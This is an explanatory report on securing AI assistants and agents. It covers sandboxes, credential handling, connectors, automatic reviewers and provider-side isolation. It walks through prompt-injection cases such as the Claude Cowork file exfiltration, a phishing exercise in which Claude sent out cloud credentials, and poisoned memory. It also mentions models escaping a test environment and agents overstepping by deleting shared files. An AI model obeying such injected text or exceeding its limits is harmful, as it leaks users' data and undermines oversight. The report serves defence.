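Commercial products do not fit these rows exactly. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of network access for Claude Code cloud sessions: None, Trusted, Custom and Full. Even at None, a session can reach Anthropic's own interface, GitHub (a code-hosting service) through a separate proxy, and any connectors the user has enabled. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a similar minimum for its coding agent, which can always copy and update the user's code repositories.

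The default in Anthropic's cloud is Trusted, a long list of package sources, code-hosting sites and cloud services. It includes every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where any customer can rent storage. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists about 70 domains in a comparable preset for Codex, the company's coding agent, including the main domains of Google, Microsoft and GitHub. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security company PromptArmor, warns that OpenAI's preset leaves several ways for data to get out, and that researchers have demonstrated attacks that still work. So a preset for installing packages gives much weaker protection than a download-only mirror, although users may choose either for that purpose.

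OpenAI turns off internet access by default while its Codex agent is working. Before the agent starts, a setup script can use the full internet to install software. Stored secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Instructions the agent reads later therefore cannot lead it to those secrets, but a malicious package installed during setup could have access to both the secrets and the internet.

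Users who turn on network access for Codex can restrict it to the types of web request meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, though a read request can still carry some data in its URL. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In this setup, web searches use stored copies of pages, so the agent does not contact live sites.

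Network restrictions can fail because of a bug in the software that enforces them. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a bug in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. If the user had not listed any permitted domains, the software did not properly enforce the network limits, so the strictest configuration could leave the network open. Anthropic fixed the bug, which the advisory rates as low in severity. Administrators can check for such bugs by trying to reach a forbidden server from inside the sandbox after each update.

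### The Claude Cowork disclosure

In January 2026, files could leave Claude Cowork even though its virtual machine and allowlist both worked as designed. On 14 January, Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) drew attention to PromptArmor's findings. PromptArmor had documented the problem two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

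Anthropic later explained that Cowork's allowlist included the company's own API, which Cowork needs to work. In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious file in the user's chosen folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was approved, not whose account the request used.

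The file limits reduced the damage by restricting access to the chosen folder. But users choose a folder because it holds the documents they want to work on, and in this test the folder held confidential ones. The researchers first used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time, also followed the instructions.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that domain, whereas it previously thought of the allowlist as a set of destinations that were safe to contact. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to answer questions, but the API also accepts file uploads from anyone with an account. Similarly, a company may approve a code-hosting site for downloads without intending to let an agent publish code there. Before approving a domain, an administrator therefore needs to know what a stranger with an account on the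 same service could receive through it.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, rejecting any that use someone else's key. The proxy also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic's servers could not have made this check. The stolen files arrived with a valid key and went to that key's own account, like any customer's upload, and nothing in the request showed that it came from another person's Cowork session. The virtual machine on the user's side has a record of the token it was given, so a different key can be detected there immediately.

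Running the proxy inside the virtual machine is also a weakness, because a program that gained administrator rights there, as researchers managed on Windows, could presumably interfere with it. In principle, a proxy on the same computer but outside the virtual machine could also compare the tokens, and an attacker who controlled only the virtual machine could not switch it off.

The fix applies to one service. A proxy that checks only the destination has the same gap for every other approved domain, and closing it requires code written for the way each service identifies accounts.

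PromptArmor also says the weakness predates Cowork. According to The Decoder, the firm says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already disclosed it in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged the report but did not fix the weakness. If that is right, Anthropic released Cowork with a known weakness that could leak users' files.

### The February 2026 exercise

The harmful instructions in the Cowork case were hidden in a file, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise a month later, they came from the user. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, as colleagues often do. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

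Claude followed the prompt in almost every run, so its compliance was not due to chance. But every run used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often Claude would follow other prompts of this kind, or how often employees fall for such emails.

The model-level defences missed the attack because they compare what the model is about to do with what the user wants. They can react when a web page tells Claude to send a password that the user never mentioned, but here the instruction came from the user. Developers also have legitimate reasons to move credentials between systems, so a model that always refused to do this would fail at ordinary work. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

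Blocking access to the credential files or blocking the outgoing transfer would have stopped the attack, but Claude Code's current defaults don't guarantee either protection. The sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read most of the computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to protect. That list doesn't apply to Claude's own file-reading tool, which needs a separate rule.

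The network default is stricter, because the list of permitted domains starts empty. But Claude Code usually prompts the user to approve a new domain, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of its permission prompts. An employee who had just agreed to run a colleague's instructions might well approve the connection too. A company can take this decision away from employees with a setting that blocks unlisted domains without prompting the user.

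After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The safest way to protect a key is to keep it out of the sandbox. An attacker, a careless user or the model itself then cannot find it there.

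Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Inside the machine, Git, the program that exchanges code with GitHub, has only a limited credential that an outside proxy recognises. When Claude uploads changes, the proxy verifies this credential and checks that the changes go to the session's current branch (a separate line of work). The proxy then attaches the user's real token and forwards the request. Requests to GitHub's programming interface can reach only the repositories attached to that session.

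OpenAI calls such a proxy a credential broker and recommends one for third-party services. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes the same design for sandboxes that other companies rent, with separate network rules for each sandbox. A service with many tenants could use those rules to make each tenant's credential available only to that tenant's sandbox.

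A broker prevents theft of the credential but not all misuse of it. Code in the sandbox can still send a harmful request, and the broker will add the real credential if the request satisfies its rules. This makes the broker another confused deputy. The GitHub proxy reduces the risk because it also checks the branch and repository. A broker that checked only the destination would let the code do anything the real credential allows, though only while the sandbox was running.

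Small configuration mistakes can weaken the protection. In Claude Code's version, the user can name the servers that may receive each credential. If the user names none, the proxy inserts the real key in requests to any permitted domain. The user can also hide only the secret part of a file by describing what it looks like. If the description matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default.

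Users can also bypass the design by putting a key in the sandbox themselves. Anthropic's cloud environments let users define settings that every session receives, but Anthropic warns that anyone who uses the environment can read the values. In a shared environment, that includes every member of the organisation.

Sometimes a sandbox has to contain a credential, for example to identify itself to the service that controls it. OpenAI gives developers an environment key for this purpose. OpenAI assumes that code written by the agent can read the key, so the key can only connect an environment to the service. The developer's main key, which can start sessions and run models, stays outside the sandbox.

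### Short-lived tokens and revocation

For credentials that might leak, a provider can limit what each one permits and how long it works. Suppose the shop keeps 5,000 files in online storage and the model needs to read 40 of them. The service could give the sandbox a read-only token for those 40 files that expires after an hour, or the manager could paste in a permanent key for the whole store. A thief copies the credential 20 minutes into the session:

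| | One-hour read-only token | Permanent key |
|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | 40 | 5,000 |
| What the thief can do | Read | Read, change and delete |
| Access if nobody notices | 40 minutes | Until someone cancels the key |
| Access if the owner notices after 30 days | 40 minutes | 720 hours |
| What the owner has to check afterwards | What the 40 files reveal | What all 5,000 reveal, and whether any have changed |

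The permanent key gives the thief over 1,000 times as much time in the 30-day case. But a program can copy 40 files in seconds, so the one-hour limit would probably not protect them. The narrow scope protects the other 4,960. The time limit helps more when someone finds the token later, for instance in a log or a saved copy of the sandbox's disk, because it will have expired.

An agent that works for days on short-lived tokens needs a new one every hour. If the sandbox contains a long-lived credential for requesting them, a thief can steal it and keep getting new tokens. A broker outside the sandbox can renew the tokens instead and stop when the session ends.

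Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. It works best when each session has its own credential. Anthropic gives every Cowork virtual machine a token with fewer rights than the user's login. If a session behaves suspiciously, Anthropic can cancel its token without logging the user out. If several agents share one permanent key, cancelling it stops all of them, so a company may hesitate to cancel a stolen key while the thief still has access.

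As with login tokens, cancelling a stolen token takes effect immediately only if the receiving service checks for cancelled tokens. Otherwise the thief could still use it for the remaining 40 minutes. OpenAI advises developers to replace keys regularly and to revoke them as soon as they suspect exposure. Regular replacement limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, even if nobody detects the theft. If the shop replaced its permanent key every 30 days, a thief could use a stolen copy for at most 30 days, unless the shop stored the new key in the same exposed place.

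## Permissions for tools and connected accounts

The shop manager now wants the assistant to handle supplier emails, so it needs access to a mailbox. The code sandbox offers little protection because the connector reads and sends mail from outside it. The manager's safety depends on which permissions the assistant has and what the service checks before carrying out a model's request.

### How an assistant gets access to a mailbox

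Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in late 2024. With MCP, developers write one piece of software for each AI product and one for each outside service, instead of a separate connector for every pairing. Connecting 10 products to 50 services then takes 60 pieces of software rather than 500.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security, describe its three parts. The host is the app the manager uses. The client is the component inside the host that handles the protocol. The server is the connector itself, which offers tools such as searching mail or sending a message. The model never contacts the mailbox directly. A typical connection works like this:

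1. **Consent.** The manager clicks a button to connect the mailbox. The mail provider's own login page opens, so the AI service never receives the password.
2. **Scopes.** The page lists the permissions the assistant wants, such as reading mail or sending it. Engineers call these scopes.
3. **Token.** If the manager agrees, the mail provider issues a token limited to those scopes, and the connector's operator stores it.
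4. **Tool call.** The manager later asks what a supplier wrote. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The host checks the request against its rules and may ask the manager to approve it, and the connector sends it on with the token.
5. **Result.** The mail provider checks the token and returns the messages. The host puts their text into the model's context.

The manager consents once, perhaps months before a particular message goes out, and the consent covers all messages of that kind. When a request to send an email arrives, the mail provider can check that the token permits sending, but not whether the manager wanted that email sent.

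### Instructions from outsiders

Anyone who knows the manager's address can send text that the assistant will read. In a prompt injection attack, that text contains instructions, and the model follows them. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

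This makes the model a confused deputy. The attacker is not allowed to read the mailbox but can write to it, while the assistant is allowed to read everything and send mail in the manager's name. The login, the token and the connector all work correctly during the attack.

An ordinary mail program doesn't have this problem because it displays an email's text and never acts on it. A language model receives the manager's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's instructions priority, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers have disclosed several leaks from connected assistants. Gaire and colleagues reconstruct one that involved the database service Supabase.

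### Removing permissions one at a time

Suppose the assistant can read all the manager's mail and send messages to anyone, and an email like the one in Anthropic's example arrives. Each row of this table removes one permission and leaves the others in place.

| Permission removed | What the attack can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending to new addresses | Forward mail to an unknown address | Send false or confidential messages to existing contacts |
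| Sending without the manager's click | Send anything on its own | Leave a misleading draft for the manager to send |
| Reading mail older than a week | Expose older messages | Forward the past week's mail |
| Reading mail from strangers | Reach the model directly from an unknown address | Arrive in a message that a colleague forwards |
| Reading any mail | Reach the model through the mailbox, or take mail from it | Nothing through this connector |

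The first restriction stops this attack and barely inconveniences the manager, since most supplier mail goes to known addresses. The last restriction stops every attack through the mailbox, but an assistant that can only send dictated messages is hardly worth connecting.

These restrictions are strongest if the mail provider enforces them. If the provider offers only "read" and "send" scopes, the token gives access to the whole mailbox, and the one-week limit exists only in the connector's code. A bug in the connector or a stolen token would bypass that limit. A drafts-only setting has the same weakness if the provider combines drafting and sending in one scope.

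Permissions can also combine across connectors. Gaire and colleagues warn that attackers can use read-only access in one place to trigger changes in another. If the assistant has read-only access to mail but can share files from the manager's online drive, an attacker could send an email instructing it to share a folder with a stranger. The manager therefore has to consider everything the assistant can read together with everything it can do.

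Another approach divides the work between two agents. One reads the mail but can't send anything, and it returns only fixed fields, such as a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount. The other sends replies and never receives the original text. The fields leave no place for a hidden instruction, although a false amount could still get through. Anthropic points out that this design creates a new risk, because if the second agent trusts the first one's output more than it would trust an email, it is more likely to follow an instruction that does get through.

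### How often prompt injection succeeds

Gray Swan's single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. It had found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, much easier to attack. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

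Gray Swan has since built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. It uses attacks that people devised in public competitions, which aim at harm such as data theft or unwanted payments. This table collects the results for newer models alongside the older ones:

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
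|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, July 2026 | Not given | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
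| Claude Fable 5.1 | Indirect injection, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Indirect injection, September 2026 | Not given | 9.2% after 15 |

The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September ones from Anthropic. Opus 5's failure rate after 15 attempts more than doubled from July to September, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so figures from different editions can't show whether models have improved. In the September edition, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company, and most of the others failed 24 to 53 per cent of the time after 15 attempts.

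Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases where the model operated a graphical screen, 0.3 per cent of coding cases and none where it used tools. Tool use is the closest of these to a mail connector, so the manager's assistant would be fairly safe, judging by this benchmark.

In a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models for practice, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Without extra protection, 9.26 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the attacker succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts and in 7 scenarios. Detectors that scan incoming text for injections reduced Fable's figures to 2.05 per cent and 18 scenarios.

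So the model that scored best against known attacks was far from the best against an attacker trained on the scenarios. Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact setup and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That reasoning is fair for a one-off attack on a stranger, but it applies less to a widely used product that an attacker can buy and practise on.

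Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when a prompt-injection attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Connected accounts bring in this kind of outside content. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests.

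The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The risk to users from a given failure rate depends on the attack. An attacker who wants one company's mail can try repeatedly, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters most. If any mailbox will do, the attacker can send the same email to a million mailboxes with connected assistants, and at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 of those attacks would work.

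Permissions then determine how much harm those successes do. The attacker may receive mail from 1,000 people if the assistants can send to any address, but if the assistants can only write drafts, each message reaches the attacker only if someone sends it.

### Why people approve too much

A product can ask the user for approval before each risky action. Gaire and colleagues describe this as the main defence in MCP products and often the only one. Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code suggests that this defence is weak. The company had earlier reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

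Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Engineers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

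The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and real users may be more careful. But low stakes probably don't fully explain the decline over a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Users may pay more attention to approval prompts when they see fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may disagree with plans more often, but plans are also less frequent and easier to understand than commands.

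Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts, because the service can let commands run freely inside fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut prompts by 84 per cent. It works less well for email, because a sandbox can't contain a message once it is sent, and nobody can reliably recall it. A sensible compromise for the manager's assistant is to ask only before writing to a new recipient or attaching a file, and to show the full address and text.

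### Automatic review

Anthropic now has software do most of the reviewing in Claude Code through a feature called auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. A scan of incoming text adds a warning if something looks like an injection, and a second model, the reviewer, judges each risky action before it happens.

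The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the text that tools returned or the main model's explanations. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't reach it directly, and the main model's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the manager asked for a summary and the assistant tries to forward a month of mail, the reviewer can detect the mismatch without reading the email that prompted it.

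To save computing time, the reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

An action is overeager when the model tries to help but does more than the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52 real cases in the sample, which came from Anthropic employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The figure for harmless actions is more precise because it comes from 10,000 real actions by employees.

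In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The same mistake could happen with email. If the manager writes "sort out the invoice from the printer", that could mean checking, questioning or paying it, and a reviewer may treat any of these as authorised.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. This is a strong result for automatic review, but the dangers tested were obvious. Anthropic doesn't recommend the feature as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

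Anthropic has also commissioned outside tests of the feature. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable review feature. OpenAI released a new version of that feature shortly before Anthropic published the results.

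Willison objects to relying on AI for this kind of protection because its decisions are not fully predictable. He prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic also recommends using the reviewer as one layer inside a sandbox. They differ over how much to trust an automatic reviewer without such limits. Mailboxes often lack them because the task itself requires reading outsiders' text and sending replies.

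### Local and remote connectors

A local connector runs on the user's computer, and a remote one runs on a server that someone else operates. Anthropic considers this difference more important than it seems. An administrator can read a local connector's code, approve one version and prevent it from changing. The operator of a remote connector can change its behaviour at any time, so a past check is weak evidence of what the connector does now.

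Gaire and colleagues describe attackers who exploit this by publishing a useful connector and altering it after people have installed it. Others imitate a trusted connector's name so that the host sends requests to the wrong one. A malicious operator can also put instructions in a connector's tool descriptions, which the model reads when choosing a tool. The researchers recommend signing connectors and tool definitions, which would let a host detect a change and ask for approval again. A signature does not help if the approved server itself starts handling data differently.

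A malicious local connector may be able to read files on the user's computer that have nothing to do with its task, whereas a remote mail connector can misuse only the mailbox token and whatever the model sends it.

Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to test them first with fake data in an isolated environment. Such a test can reveal a carelessly built connector, but it would miss one that causes no harm until it receives real data.

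### Poisoned memory

The effects of an injection normally end when the conversation does, unless the assistant has already acted. Memory changes this. Suppose a stranger's email on Monday says that the printer's bank details have changed, and tells the assistant to remember the new account number:

1. The assistant reads the email and saves the number as a note.
2. The manager deletes the email and closes the conversation.
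3. On Thursday, the manager asks the assistant to prepare the printer's payment.
4. The service adds the note to the context, and the assistant uses the attacker's account number.

By Thursday, the note looks like something the manager wanted the assistant to know. The email that would show where the note came from is gone. The note passes a tenant check, and a detector that scans only new messages doesn't flag it.

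An injected note becomes more dangerous if the assistant later gains new permissions. The note may have seemed harmless on Monday, when the assistant could only read mail. If the manager connects a payment service on Wednesday, the same note can affect where money goes. A note that loads in 100 sessions also gives the attacker up to 100 chances to succeed, though repeating the same text is less effective than adapting it each time.

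Besides product memory, Anthropic lists project instructions, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where this can happen. It expects checks at the start of each session to become more common. A service could also record where each note came from, which the assistant didn't know on Thursday, and ask the user before saving anything that originated in an outsider's text.

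### Whose identity should an agent use?

In the mailbox example, the assistant acts through the manager's account, so the mail provider's records may not show whether a person or a model wrote a message. Anthropic describes it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions.

An agent with its own identity is easier to control than one that uses an employee's account. The company can see which actions were the agent's, give it fewer permissions than any employee and block it without locking anyone out. This matters more as agents start to work without waiting for a prompt, because an agent using a person's account can then act while that person is asleep or after they have left the company.

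Borrowing the user's identity helps when several people share an agent. Suppose the manager may read the payroll but a sales assistant may not. If the agent has its own account with access to the payroll, the sales assistant can ask it what a colleague earns, which makes the agent a confused deputy even without a malicious email. If the agent borrows the sales assistant's permissions instead, it can't open the payroll.

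Anthropic expects a solution that combines the two. In one version, a token would name both the person and the agent, and an action would be allowed only if both have permission for it. The sales assistant's request would fail because the sales assistant lacks access, and a request to delete the manager's mailbox would fail if the agent has no permission to delete. Claude Cowork's session tokens are a step in this direction, but outside services would also need to recognise such tokens. Anthropic calls for common identity standards, and NIST, the US standards agency, has a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents.

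## Separating the service from the provider's staff and other systems

The provider's employees run the machines that hold the shop manager's mail and spreadsheet. Some employees need access to keep the service working, and an attacker who steals one of their accounts gets the same access. Providers therefore divide their systems into zones and control every connection between them, so that someone who steals a salesperson's laptop can't use it to reach customers' conversations or the model's weights.

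### Zones and crossings

Providers publish little about their internal layout. A typical design separates the public service, the model servers, customer data, the weights, the research clusters and the office systems:

| Crossing | What has to pass | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public service to model servers | The context for each reply | Both services prove their identity |
| Public service to customer data | One tenant's records | Service identity and the tenant's identifier |
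| Weights to model servers | A copy of the weights when a server starts | Read-only access for particular servers |
| Customer data to research clusters | Conversations that the provider may use for training | A reviewed export that leaves out users who opted out |
| Research clusters to other systems | Software packages | Network segmentation and blocked outbound traffic |
| Office systems to customer data or weights | An engineer's commands during a repair | Temporary access, a second person's approval and logs |

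Network segmentation lets machines in one zone reach another zone only through a few guarded gateways. It can't detect whether an attacker has taken over a program that uses a permitted route, so the services also authenticate each other. Each one holds a secret key and a certificate from the provider, and both sides check the other's certificate before exchanging data. The receiving service then looks up what the caller is allowed to request. An attacker who takes over the search service can still request any tenant's files, unless each request must also carry proof of which user is waiting for the answer.

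How long staff have access matters as much as how many of them have it. Suppose 100 engineers have permanent access to a customer database. Over a year, that gives a total of 876,000 hours during which a stolen account would work. If the engineers instead request access only when they need it, and together make 500 two-hour requests a year, the total is 1,000 hours.

If access requires a second person's approval, someone who steals one employee's account also has to deceive a colleague. But colleagues who approve many requests may stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did. Logs show who read what, though they don't prevent access, and they are reliable only if the people they record can't edit them.

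These rules are hardest to maintain in an emergency. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that administrators generally get highly privileged access during an outage, and that someone backing up a live server could accidentally copy customers' data. Criminals try to steal administrators' accounts to get this privileged access.

Weights are easier to guard than conversations in one respect, because they are large. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte set of weights takes about nine days to copy, which gives the provider time to notice. A 20-kilobyte conversation takes about a sixtieth of a second, so the provider has to block connections to the destination or prevent unauthorized access to the conversation.

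### Anthropic's hardening programme

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. Claude Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls weren't built for, and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it. The company lists these results:

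- It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.
- Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a program that gets hold of weights needs an approved route to send them out.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- It retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. A shared service can connect two zones that the network otherwise separates.
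- It tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run.
- It expanded monitoring on individual machines, so that staff can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic says that during this programme it overlooked the environments used to test models, especially those run by other companies.

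An outsider can check almost none of this. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were before and after, so "reducing" could mean a cut of 10 per cent or 90 per cent. A customer can test whether code in a Claude sandbox can reach the internet, but not whether a training cluster can. The post doesn't mention approval by a second person. Anthropic plans an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but it concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, not this programme.

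The list is still useful to a customer because it names specific measures that an auditor could test, unlike a general promise to take security seriously. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could count the accounts with standing access or try to open an outbound connection from a cluster.

### What OpenAI and Google have announced

OpenAI published a similar plan for its research clusters after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, high-risk model code must now run in virtual machine sandboxes. The sandbox and the cluster separately limit the code's network access, so an attacker who gets past the sandbox's limits is still restricted by the cluster's. OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent a program from changing its own network limits, and it has removed a login that many research workloads shared.

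OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, which is the result that separating research systems from customer systems is meant to achieve. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the underlying records are not public.

Google makes a stronger claim about its own staff. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes protected environments that help isolate data from Google's administrators as well as from other tenants. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) adds that Binary Authorization permits only signed, authorised code to run. An employee who altered a program to copy customer data would therefore have to get it approved before it could run.

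### Who may read a conversation

Under OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, authorised staff may read users' content to answer a support request, find the cause of a fault or handle legal matters. They may also use it to improve the company's models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI limits access to people who need it for their work, requires them to complete security and privacy training first, and logs every access.

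Opting out of training does not prevent OpenAI employees from reading a conversation for other reasons. If the manager opts out and later asks the support team why the spreadsheet failed to load, an employee may still read the conversation.

Providers also keep content to detect abuse. *Your data*, OpenAI's developer documentation, gives a 30-day retention period for this purpose for the main API functions. OpenAI does not train on content sent through those functions. Some functions need to store content for longer, for example to continue a saved conversation.

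Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider keeps none of a request's content after processing it. OpenAI's agreement covers only eligible functions, and other functions may store content even for customers who have the agreement. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company keeps them for manual review and reporting because the law requires it to report apparent cases. The same announcement set September 2026 as the start of another arrangement, Private Safety Processing, and the developer documentation lists which functions are eligible for it.

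Shorter retention leaves less data for a thief or a curious employee to take, or for a court to demand. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a day and each takes ten seconds to answer. With 30 days of retention, someone who breaks into the store can copy 300,000 requests at once. With zero retention, an intruder can copy only requests in progress, about one at any moment, and would have to stay undetected for 30 days to collect as many.

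But even that one request is readable in the server's memory while the model processes it. Someone with enough control over the machine could copy it, and the customer can't verify the provider's claim that the software doesn't log it.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

The model needs readable text, so the manager's phone can't simply encrypt the question to hide it from the provider. Confidential computing limits which parts of the server can read the question.

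On an ordinary cloud machine, the software that runs the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can read all their memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD chips prevent this. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. It also detects attempts to swap the contents of memory or replace them with an older copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the links that carry data to it.

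A user's device needs evidence that it is talking to such a machine and not to an ordinary server that merely claims to be one. Remote attestation provides it:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The chip puts the fingerprint into a report and signs it with a key that derives from secrets set during manufacture.
3. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
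4. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected machine can read it.

Attestation is only as useful as the list in step 3. If the provider alone writes the list and nobody else can inspect the software, attestation proves that the server runs what the provider chose, which the user already assumed.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. A request goes through these steps:

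1. The device prepares the prompt and a short routing label that doesn't identify the user. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without revealing whose it is.
2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, suggests a group of servers without knowing who is asking.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and confirms that its software appears in a public log. It then encrypts the request for those servers only.
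4. The request travels through a relay that another company operates, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also replaces the encryption keys of its disk at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Apple built the servers without the remote command line and general-purpose logging that administrators normally use. Staff receive only measurements that Apple defined and reviewed in advance. An engineer therefore has no approved way to read a prompt during an outage, whereas a temporary-access system would grant permission and record the access.

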